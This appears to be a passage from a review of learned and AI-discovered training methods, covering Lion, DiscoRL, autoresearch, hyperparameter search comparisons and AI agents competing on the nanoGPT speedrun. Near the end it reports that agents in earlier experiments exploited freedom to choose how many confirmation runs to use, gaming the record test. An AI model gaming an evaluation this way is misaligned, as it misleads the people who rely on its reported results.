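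*Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) explains that Lion in effect minimises the loss within these limits. AdamW appears to do the same, but the convergence proof for Lion does not work for AdamW. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) used the theory developed for Lion to analyse Muon, an optimiser that people had designed.

*Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) proves how fast Lion converges. Its bound on the size of the gradient shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. No method can guarantee a faster rate under the same standard assumptions.

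This theorem requires a weight decay of no more than 1/(2ηT). For a run of 100,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001, the limit is 0.05. Chen and colleagues used 0.01 for their largest language model, which is within the limit, but 10 for the image classifier in the earlier example, which is 200 times the limit. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) allows for much noisier gradients but raises the limit for the same run only to about 0.07. It also proves the same convergence rate for plain sign descent, so the theory does not explain why Lion's two mixing proportions help.

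A readable rule can take a lot of trial and error to find. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls Lion interpretable but leaves direct program search out of its own experiments. Lion's search had to evaluate about 30,000 programs even though it started from AdamW, and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting in an environment, each evaluation usually takes far more computation. (Language models can now propose changes to programs, which may reduce the number of useless candidates.)

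People can then combine such a rule with others. Bolatov and colleagues designed LionMuon, which takes one Muon step followed by one or more Lion steps, using the same momentum for both. Lion steps need less computation than Muon steps and no communication between chips. On language models with 124 million and 355 million parameters, LionMuon reached a lower loss than Lion, Muon or AdamW when every second or fifth step was a Muon step. The researchers proved a convergence bound for the combination but still had to find the ratio between its two learning rates by experiment.

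Chen and colleagues' search could not have found the Muon half of this method because their list of functions did not include matrix multiplication, which Muon uses at every step. They acknowledge that their search space favoured rules similar to popular existing optimisers and could not express more advanced methods. People chose this search space before the search began, and it excluded the family of optimisers that later did best in Wen and colleagues' comparison.

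## DiscoRL: a reinforcement-learning rule learned from many agents

VeLO and Lion change how a network reduces a loss that people have already written down. In reinforcement learning, people have to invent more of the loss, because nobody can supply the right answers in advance. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025), a *Nature* paper from Google DeepMind, describes training a neural network to do much of this work. The result is called DiscoRL.

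### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error in an environment such as a video game. The agents in this section are neural networks that play games or control simulated robots. At each step, the agent receives an observation, and its policy gives a probability for every available action. The agent takes one of these actions and receives a reward, which may be zero. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, but the reward for a good move may arrive hundreds of steps later.

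Many algorithms therefore also train the agent to predict value, the total reward it can expect from its current position onwards. A discount factor, γ, makes distant rewards count for less. One common rule sets the target for each prediction at

target = reward + γ × predicted value of the next position.

Suppose an agent predicts a value of 8, takes an action, receives no reward, and reaches a position that it values at 10. With γ = 0.99, the target is 9.9. The rule raises the prediction from 8 towards 9.9 and makes the action more likely, because the outcome was better than expected. Using one prediction as the target for another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn without waiting for the real rewards, but it can also spread errors from one prediction to another. The designer of an update rule has to decide how far ahead the agent should look, how much to rely on bootstrapping,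 and whether value is the best thing to predict.

### Two predecessors

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) automated the first two decisions by using meta-gradients to adjust γ and λ, which controls bootstrapping, while the agent trained. The agent updated its weights on one batch of experience, and the outer loop calculated how different settings would have changed its performance on another. On 57 Atari games, the median score rose from 211.9% with fixed settings to 292.9%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%.

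However, the outer loop needs its own discount factor to measure performance, and Xu and colleagues set it by hand. Their method scored 292.9% with a value of 0.995 and 221.6% with 0.99. A reward 100 steps away keeps 61% of its value at 0.995 and 37% at 0.99, so people were still deciding how far ahead the agent should look.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tried to learn the whole update rule. In its method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs a policy and 30 numbers with no preassigned meaning. A second network determines how both should change. After meta-training in 15 toy environments, this network had learned to use the numbers much like value predictions. A simple model could recover the true values from them, even for several discount factors.

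Agents trained with LPG beat human scores on 14 Atari games, although its meta-training included no Atari games. LPG still performed worse than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on Atari as a whole. Oh, Hessel and colleagues also tried a version with a conventional value prediction. This version was easier to meta-train but produced a worse rule. The full version was very unstable without several penalties that the researchers added, for example to stop the predictions from becoming too certain.

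### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL follows the same plan on a much larger scale. Each agent outputs its policy, π, and two sets of numbers without a fixed meaning. One set, y, depends on the current observation, and the other, z, also depends on the action. Discovery then repeats four steps:

1. Many agents act in their own environments and record their outputs and rewards.
2. A shared meta-network reads a short stretch of each record and produces targets for π, y and z.
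3. Each agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The outer loop measures how well the updated agents perform and uses a meta-gradient to improve the meta-network.

The loss for an agent is

D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + two further terms,

where the hats mark the targets and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. The meta-network reads each record backwards, so the target for one moment can depend on what happened afterwards. It starts with random weights, and its first targets are therefore useless.

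At first, y and z have no effect on how the agent acts. They become useful only if the meta-network learns both what the agent should predict and how to use those predictions when setting targets for the policy. The outer loop has to find both together, which is one reason meta-training LPG was so difficult.

To calculate the meta-gradient, the researchers differentiated through a window of agent updates, which takes a lot of memory. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reorganised this calculation and cut memory use up to tenfold.

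After discovery, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch. The released version has 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's PyTorch conversion of the network.

### What the researchers supplied

Value prediction was built into DiscoRL. The two further terms in the loss train outputs whose meaning people fixed in advance. One output predicts the value of each action, using targets from an existing formula called Retrace. The other predicts the agent's policy at the next step. The meta-network also receives advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. In this respect DiscoRL began with more human knowledge than LPG, whose agents had no conventional value prediction.

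The outer loop also relies on a hand-designed method. The researchers used advantage actor-critic (A2C) to estimate how an agent's weights affect its reward, with a separate value network that exists only during discovery. The learned rule can therefore differ from A2C, but the outer loop uses A2C's estimates to improve it. People also chose the agents' architecture, the distance D and the rewards, and most of the rewards came from the games' designers.

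### Results on Atari and beyond

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on them, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper. On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, so a few extreme games do not dominate it. Disco57 beat every published hand-designed rule in the comparison. It also needed less running time than MuZero, a strong earlier system that plans ahead with a learned model of the game.

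This test used new agents but the same games that were used to learn the rule. Results on other games are better evidence that Disco57 is a general method. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. It would have come third in a 2021 competition on NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, without using any rewards or subtasks designed for that game.

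Discovery used 128 agents and 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours. The best rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or roughly three ordinary training runs per game. These figures don't include the human research that went into designing DiscoRL, so comparing them with years of human research makes discovery seem to take less effort than it did.

Oh and colleagues also examined what y and z represented, though nobody has a full account of what each number means. The predictions often spiked shortly before important events, such as a large reward. They contained information about how evenly the policy would soon spread its probability across actions, and they depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value prediction did. When the researchers disturbed later predictions, the targets for earlier ones changed, so the meta-network had learned a form of bootstrapping.

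### Choosing the environments

In 2020, Oh, Hessel and colleagues suggested that researchers might one day build suitable sets of environments instead of developing algorithms by hand. Their own results were consistent with this idea, since their learned rule, LPG, did better on Atari as they added toy environments to its training. One type of environment, which somebody had to think of including, helped a great deal. In it, the agent's first action decides a reward that arrives only at the end, so a rule has to connect causes with distant effects.

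DiscoRL's second version, Disco103, learned from Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. Because Disco103 had learned from ProcGen and DMLab-30, its gains on games that neither version had used are more informative. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. But its discovery run also used 206 agents and nearly twice as much computing time, so the extra environments may not explain the whole improvement.

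Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, asked whether people need to design the environments at all. He repeated the discovery procedure on a small scale with 16 games made from random neural networks. In each game, one network determines how the state changes, a second picks a preferred action and penalises any other, and a third scores the resulting state. Every game lasts 128 steps. Gaspard kept only games in which a standard algorithm learned to beat simple repeated actions, then chose the 16 from these, partly at random.

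The resulting rule trained better agents than the untrained meta-network did on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed. It beat DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from the 2010s, on only one. The table gives average scores (higher is better) on the six human-designed games.

| Game | Untrained meta-network | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
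| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 also lost to DQN on four of the six, including two Atari games from its discovery set. The agents here were small networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen, and they trained for only four million steps, so these losses do not contradict the *Nature* results. They suggest that Disco103's advantage depends on the kind of agent and the length of training.

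GREMLIN's weakness is harder to explain. It had only one discovery run, with less than a hundredth of the experience used to discover Disco57. The random games may also have been unsuitable for discovering a rule, since they give a reward at every step. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing a jointed arm to build momentum before it can reach the goal. After 500,000 steps, agents trained with GREMLIN's rule still almost always failed, though four out of five had learned the task by four million steps.

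### Testing Disco103 under other conditions

Disco103 carries a memory from one update to the next throughout an agent's training. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested what this memory does in Catch, a simple game with a paddle and a falling ball. With the memory intact, agents did well when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they did well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule cope with very small rewards, though nobody programmed it to do so.

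The evidence for Disco103's other apparent strengths was weaker. When Luo swapped the game's controls partway through training, agents using Disco103 recovered faster than those using DQN, but DQN had a larger store of past experience, full of examples with the old controls. When Luo gave both methods the same capacity, DQN recovered slightly faster. In DeepSea, where an agent must find a long sequence of correct moves before it gets any reward, Disco103 solved 12 out of 15 runs at a depth of 12 moves, while A2C and DQN each solved 11. None of the three was reliable at greater depths.

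DiscoRL's environments each contained a single learner, so its rule was developed without partners who were also learning. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) applied the rule, Disco103, to cooperative tasks and compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for teams. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.49 with their training partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, partly because they collided less.

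Disco103's results were less favourable on a navigation task. The team's score rose by 1.07 during a short training run, but most of the progress came from the Disco103 agent's partner. When Luo and Li paired the trained Disco103 agent with the partner's original, untrained version, the agent did slightly worse than before training. In runs eight times longer, Disco103 overtook MAPPO.

### Learning a network or writing code

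A meta-network is only one way to represent a reinforcement-learning rule. Alexander Goldie and colleagues compared several in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They trained neural networks to replace parts of a standard algorithm, such as its optimiser or part of its loss. For each network, they also tried training another of the same size or smaller to imitate it, and fitting a formula to its outputs. Finally, they asked a language model to propose replacements as code, starting from a hand-designed algorithm. Their overall ratings were as follows.

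| Method | Extra experience needed | Speed of meta-training | Easy to interpret? | Handles complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a network directly | High | Slow | No | Best |
| Copy it into a network of the same size | None | Slow | No | Good |
| Copy it into a smaller network | None | Medium | No | Good |
| Fit a formula to it | None | Medium to slow | Partly | Poor |
| Language model proposes code | Low | Fast | Yes | Medium |

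When the task was to replace part of the loss, the language model's code did worst on the environments used for meta-training and best on new ones. The code stayed close to PPO, the hand-designed algorithm it started from, and PPO already works in many settings. When the optimiser took about 20 inputs, the language model usually failed to use them well. Goldie and colleagues could not test it on LPG because there was no known algorithm of that form for it to start from. They ran each meta-training method only once per case. Their language model was o3-mini, from early 2025, so newer models may do better with complicated rules.

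*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) used a language model to edit up to five parts of a working algorithm, first one at a time and then together. Short training runs eliminated most candidates, and only five finalists received full-length runs. Each search took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for testing every candidate fully. The search improved all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 32% to 84% for the three starting algorithms. Most winning programs replaced the usual squared error with a loss that is less sensitive to extreme values, a change that people can read and reuse.

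These gains depended heavily on the starting code, which Li and colleagues had mostly written themselves. When they started from well-tuned public code on nine of the tasks, the median gain was 2.6%. That figure may be too high, because they picked the best of the five finalists using the same three-run scores that they reported, and scores can vary enormously between runs. One program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on the same task. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the search raised their own code's score from 5,094 to 9,054, which was still below the 11,002 that the public code scored before the language model changed it.

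## Autoresearch: a language model that edits the training script

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a small program that lets a language model edit almost all of a training script. Here, "agent" again means a language model, not a game-playing network as in DiscoRL.

### Three files and one score

Autoresearch has three main files. The first, prepare.py, supplies the training text and measures the finished model, and the agent may not change it. The second, train.py, contains the model, the optimisers (Muon and AdamW) and the training loop in about 630 lines, all of which the agent may rewrite. The third, program.md, contains instructions in plain English.

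*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes the loop. The agent first runs the original script to get a baseline. It then edits train.py, trains a new model for exactly 300 seconds and reads the score. It keeps the edit if the score has improved and otherwise restores the previous version. One graphics processor can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Because every experiment starts from the best script so far, the agent has to make two changes in the same edit if they help only in combination.

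The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p over all tokens) / (number of bytes in the text)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives a probability of 1/8 to a token four bytes long, that token adds 3 bits, or 0.75 bits per byte. Lower scores are better. The loss per token depends on how the text is split into tokens, since longer tokens are harder to predict but cover more text. Dividing by bytes removes this effect. The validation text has about 21 million tokens.

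According to Verdent's guide to autoresearch, the instructions in program.md tell the agent how to handle crashes and forbid it to stop and ask whether it should continue. They also tell it to discard a tiny improvement that makes the code ugly and to keep any change that deletes code without losing performance. The acceptance test therefore leaves some room for the agent's judgement.

Before the system ran, Karpathy chose the training text, the score, the five-minute limit and the starting script, which he cut down from nanochat, his project for training small language models. Verdent calls program.md the human's entire contribution to the running system, but Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, quotes Karpathy as saying that this file is "90% AI written".

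### The two-day run

Autoresearch's best-known result came from a private version, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. The agent worked on a 12-layer nanochat model for about two days, tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied the kept changes to a 24-layer model. He measured how long eight H100 processors needed to train it to beat GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combined score from 22 tests. The time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

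gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) lists the main changes, based on Karpathy's own post. The agent added a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention too diffuse, and regularised a set of embeddings that had no regularisation. It also widened some attention windows, which limit how far back a layer can look, and adjusted AdamW's decay rates, the weight decay schedule and the starting weights. Karpathy had tuned this code by hand for months and had missed these improvements, though he did not consider them novel research.

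The size of the gain also depended on how much text Karpathy chose to train the larger model on afterwards. The agent's changes allowed that model to learn more from the same text, so he cut the amount from 9.5 tokens per parameter to 8.7, which accounts for about three-quarters of the time saved. The model's average test score, 0.2690, was well above GPT-2's 0.2565, which suggested that he could cut further. But he also wanted a lower validation loss than the previous record, and the margin on that measure was very small.

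Karpathy needed an average because the test score is noisy. When he trained the previous record model seven times with the same settings, three runs fell short of GPT-2. The leaderboard's rules also allow him to reject a faster method if it bloats the code, seems too esoteric or is unlikely to work at other model sizes.

In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. This time the agent added new connections between layers in addition to tuning settings, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours.

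### What five minutes and one score favour

A fixed time limit favours any change that fits more training into five minutes. Tan reproduces the results of a public run in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments. One halved the batch size from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000 to allow more training steps. Others shortened the attention windows, which usually makes each step faster.

Larger models may need the opposite changes. In the two-day run, the agent widened attention windows, and Karpathy found in separate experiments that a 26-layer model did best with a batch of about a million tokens. The best five-minute script also depends on the hardware, since a slower processor completes fewer steps and a smaller model may then work better. A change that helps only after hours of training would look useless in a five-minute run, a problem similar to the short-horizon bias that Wu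 and colleagues described.

Training the same script twice gives slightly different scores, so an agent that accepts every improvement will sometimes keep a change whose gain was due to luck. The agent also uses the same validation text for hundreds of comparisons, which can lead to the overtuning that Schneider and colleagues measured. Karpathy's test on the larger model gave some protection, because gains due to luck would probably not have carried over to it.

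Some useful changes were outside the search space. Shortly before the two-day run, Karpathy switched nanochat to a different training dataset, ClimbMix, which another user had recommended. The record fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, more than twice the percentage gain that the agent later achieved, although the model also became slightly smaller. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent can't make this kind of change because prepare.py fixes the choice of text. The usual score could not have been used to judge the change either, because the validation text changed at the same time.

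Karpathy argues that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever objective measures exist, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He thinks the method suits any measure that is quick to evaluate or has a quick substitute, such as training a smaller network. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports the objection that he had merely rediscovered AutoML (automated machine learning). Karpathy replied that earlier searches for network designs were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write any code and learn from previous experiments.

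### A comparison with ordinary search

Most of the changes in the public run adjusted hyperparameters, so a Hacker News user asked how the agent would compare with Bayesian optimisation over the same number of five-minute runs. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reported a comparison of this kind later that month.

They wrote a program that extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's script, including the number of layers, batch size and several learning rates, and set the range for each by hand. They compared nine methods, giving each 24 hours of training time on one processor and repeating every search three times. One agent could change only the 14 hyperparameters, while another could rewrite the whole script.

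Two of the conventional methods were TPE and CMA-ES. TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) is a form of Bayesian optimisation that divides past trials into a better group and a worse one. It estimates how common each setting is in each group and favours settings with a high ratio of better-group frequency to worse-group frequency. If 30% of the better trials and 10% of the worse ones used a learning rate near 0.04, the ratio for that learning rate is 3.

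CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws its trials from a bell-shaped cloud of possible settings:

x = m + σ·z, where z is random with mean 0 and covariance C.

The centre of the cloud is m, its overall size is σ, and C determines its shape. After each group of trials, CMA-ES moves m towards the better ones and stretches the cloud in the directions that led to them. If good trials tend to combine a high learning rate with a large batch, the cloud tilts towards that combination. CMA-ES increases σ when successive moves of m are in the same direction and reduces it when they cancel out.

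The table shows the average and standard deviation of the best scores from three searches. Karpathy's original script scored about 0.991. SMAC is another form of Bayesian optimisation, and LLAMBO uses a language model to predict the scores of untested settings. Centaur is Ferreira and colleagues' hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model.

| Method | What it could change | Best bits per byte | Runs that exceeded memory |
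|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
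| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole script | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

The agent that could change only the 14 settings barely improved on the original script. On average, it changed the settings about a tenth as much between trials as CMA-ES did. Letting the agent edit the code helped, but only with a capable model. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters made no progress editing the code, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote scripts that failed in about nine out of ten trials.

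Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to conventional search without closing it, even with frontier models. That is fair for Qwen and Gemini, but Claude Opus 4.6 was only 0.0002 behind TPE, and both methods varied by about ten times as much between searches. With three searches each, this is a tie. (The comparison also leaves out the time that the language models took to generate their suggestions.)

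### Why the agents lost track of the search

Ferreira and colleagues think that small and mid-sized language models struggle to keep track of a search from a list of past trials. Their main evidence is the share of runs that failed because they ran out of memory. LLAMBO had access to its past failures, but 48% of its runs still failed, not far below the rate for random search. TPE and CMA-ES, which keep a running numerical summary of where good results lie, soon learned to avoid the settings that failed.

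A second version of LLAMBO failed in 61% of its runs, but this is weaker evidence because its prediction step never received the failed trials. Avoiding failures was not enough to get a good result. The restricted agent almost never ran out of memory but finished last in the table, while SMAC did well even though more than a third of its runs failed.

The test conditions probably also held the language models back. The researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, and none of the language models could use tools or look anything up. Ferreira and colleagues cite a result of about 0.978 for Karpathy's own agent in fewer than 100 experiments. CMA-ES achieved a similar result in more than 300, but the two ran on different processors.

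### Centaur

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes every trial, but a language model can replace the proposal in 30% of them. For those trials, the language model receives CMA-ES's mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C, along with the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It replaced the proposal almost every time. CMA-ES then updates its sampling distribution using the results of all the trials, including those the language model chose.

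In one case, CMA-ES proposed processing 61 sequences at a time, with full-context attention in every layer. The language model changed the number to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose short attention windows throughout. These settings gave the best score in that search up to that point. CMA-ES uses no information about processors or attention, so it could have found these values only by trial and error.

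However, the language model's suggestions were not better on average. In the search the researchers examined in detail, its suggestions made up 32% of the trials but only 25% of the improvements. The clearer benefit was consistency, as Centaur's results with Qwen were all close together. CMA-ES alone produced both the best single search by a conventional method, at 0.9741, and a mediocre one, at 0.9829.

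People had to choose the share of trials given to the language model, and this choice strongly affected the score. When the larger Qwen model controlled 80% of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902, almost back to the starting point. The smaller Qwen model did best with 10%, reaching 0.9744, and the larger one with 50%, reaching 0.9746, so the default of 30% was not the best choice for either. These figures come from only two searches for each alternative share.

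### Tests with newer models

The strongest model in this comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, was out of date by October 2026, when Opus 5.5 was in use. In a more recent test, which used small numerical problems instead of training scripts, Heldt (2026, *Building the Harness Automatically*) found that language models without help still did much worse than strong conventional optimisers when they had only a few trials.

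Heldt then had an agent practise by writing and testing its own optimisation programs, and condense what it had learned into 197 words of advice. This advice reduced Gemini Flash's regret, the gap between the best value it found and the best possible one, by 48%. Gemini Flash then performed about as well as Bayesian optimisation on the kind of problem used for practice. The same advice reduced Claude Sonnet's regret by 43% in one test and 49% in another. The models' weakness therefore came at least partly from lacking a good search strategy, since they could follow one when given it in writing.

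### Rewriting the optimiser during a run

Autoresearch finishes one training run before it changes the script for the next. An outer loop can also change the optimiser partway through a run, as population-based training does with hyperparameters. *Towards Dynamic Interleaving Optimizers* (Chen et al., 2026) switches between existing optimisers during training without a language model. Surrogate models help predict which optimiser will work best next. The method made training 2% to 10% faster and raised accuracy by 1% to 3%.

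In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) let an agent write new update rules during a training run. Their system, OPAL, uses Claude Opus 5.5 to monitor training and rewrite the optimiser's code, with a separate rule for each group of weights if necessary. It can respond, for example, to a sudden rise in the loss or to gradients that start to oscillate in one part of the network. OPAL keeps nothing from earlier runs. Bai and colleagues designed it for someone with a new model or data set who can afford only one serious training run.

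Their main tests used a language model with 162 million parameters from the modded-nanogpt contest. To create conditions that nobody had tuned a method for, they trained the model on Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text or used a quarter of the usual batch size. OPAL started from a well-tuned version of Muon. The researchers compared it with five methods from the contest's leaderboard, including Muon and AdamW, after making the obvious adjustments. OPAL matched or beat the best of the five in every setting.

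In the three new languages, however, OPAL's final model used weights averaged over the last updates, and only one of the five methods it was compared with did the same. The improvement over plain Muon may therefore come partly from averaging.

A test on Amharic shows more clearly what the agent added. The test started from Goldfish, which trains a small language model for each of 350 languages with one standard method. The score is the number of bits needed per sentence of new text (lower is better).

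| Training method | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Goldfish's standard method | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the standard method | 81.11 |
| Standard method with the best learning rate from a search | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from that learning rate | 80.73 |

A search over one hyperparameter did slightly better than the agent, though it required several training runs instead of one. Once the learning rate was right, the agent improved the score by only 0.16. Simple tuning could therefore have achieved most of what OPAL gained in its single run.

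The same question applies to OPAL's results on image generation, where it beat the official training methods for two models. On one, it reduced FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 2.18 to 1.83. Bai and colleagues say that researchers in this field usually don't tune the optimiser's settings, so a search might have found much of this improvement too.

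doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) extends the idea to the data, the loss and the network itself. An agent looks for things that a network is failing to learn, writes short programs to handle them and inserts these into the network as new layers while training continues. In one experiment, a network learned to carry out classical algorithms on inputs of certain sizes but failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. The new layers raised its accuracy on those sizes from 33% to 79%. A correct program works for inputs of any size, so part of this gain may reflect the agent's knowledge of the algorithms and not better learning by the network.

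In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the agent and modified its own network. It added a layer that reads the network's internal signals, and the model's accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 64% to 71%.

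## Can agents invent better training methods? Tests against human results

Autoresearch improved a script that one person had tuned. It is harder to improve on the work of many people. Many have contributed to the nanoGPT speedrun (also called modded-nanogpt), the contest where Karpathy's agent looked for ideas. Keller Jordan, one of Muon's designers, runs the contest, and entrants try to train a language model with 124 million parameters as efficiently as possible. They publish their code, so anyone can see what changed from one record to the next.

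### Two years of human records

In the contest's original track, entrants use eight H100 processors and try to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the track's history in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest made it another 1.6 times faster. METR also rated the ideas by depth. Shallow and moderate changes produced a 21-fold speed-up, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ones. However, developers later used one of the deeper ideas, Muon, in far larger models,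 so its effect on this contest understates its value.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents, Station, found a bug that people had missed for months: the compiled code was ignoring a setting. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but recent human records looked much the same, and four cases are too few to show a difference. METR also could not tell how closely people had directed the agents or how many attempts had failed.

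These ratings are judgements that METR's researcher made with help from Claude Code, and a language model may be an unreliable judge of originality. The research institute Ai2, in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026), found that small changes to the set-up could produce very different verdicts.

### Counting steps and confirming a record

A newer track of the contest isolates the optimiser. The rules fix the model and the data, and entrants can change only the update rule, the schedule, the starting weights and related hyperparameters. The winner reaches a loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes.

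Improvements on this track are often small enough to confuse with luck, because the final loss depends on the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, the AI company therefore made agents confirm every record with eight training runs, on seeds that they could not change. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. A suitable acceptance test is

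average loss < 3.28 − z·σ/√n,

where a larger z makes the test stricter. Prime Intellect required an average below 3.27859, which it says a recipe would pass by luck alone about once in a thousand times. That corresponds to a z of about 3.1 and implies that σ is about 0.0013. A single run would have needed a margin of about 0.004 to give the same confidence, nearly three times as large.

Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs because agents in its earlier experiments had exploited the freedom to choose it. An agent can still submit many borderline recipes and have one pass by luck. If 100 recipes each had a true average loss of exactly 3.28, the chance of at least one passing would be about 10%. But luck on this scale could not explain gains of hundreds of steps.

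### The August results

Prime Intellect carried out 153 runs with 18 models, giving each agent eight H200 processors and no internet access. The agents started from a tuned version of Muon that needed 3,290 steps under the eight-run test, although the contest had accepted it at 3,250. They knew that a better method existed but not what it was. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one.

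Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run for each model, including these six.

| Model | Steps needed after one day of work | Best result | Share of gap closed | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | – | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 427 | 3.0 |
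| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |

The gap is the distance between the starting point and a record of 2,600 steps. For Fable 5, the calculation is

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564/690 = 81.7%.

The 2,600 figure that Prime Intellect calls the human record comes from an open pull request, a proposed entry that the contest had not yet accepted. Prime Intellect does not name the entry's author or say whether AI contributed, which matters because agents had already set records on the same track in May. The entry might have needed more steps to pass the eight-run test. If it had needed 40 more, as the starting script did, Fable 5 would have closed 564 steps of a 650-step gap, or 86.8%.

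The order of the top models is less certain than it looks in the table. After one day, Fable 5 was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, but two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that stage. Fable 5 also worked three times as long as Opus 5 and made half of its total gain after the first day. Still, these two models led when Prime Intellect compared all of the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of output.

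### What separated strong agents from weak ones

Almost every model found similar ideas. The winning recipes kept the learning rate high for longer, limited the size of weights and updates, and averaged the weights near the end of training. The agents differed much more in how they tested these ideas.

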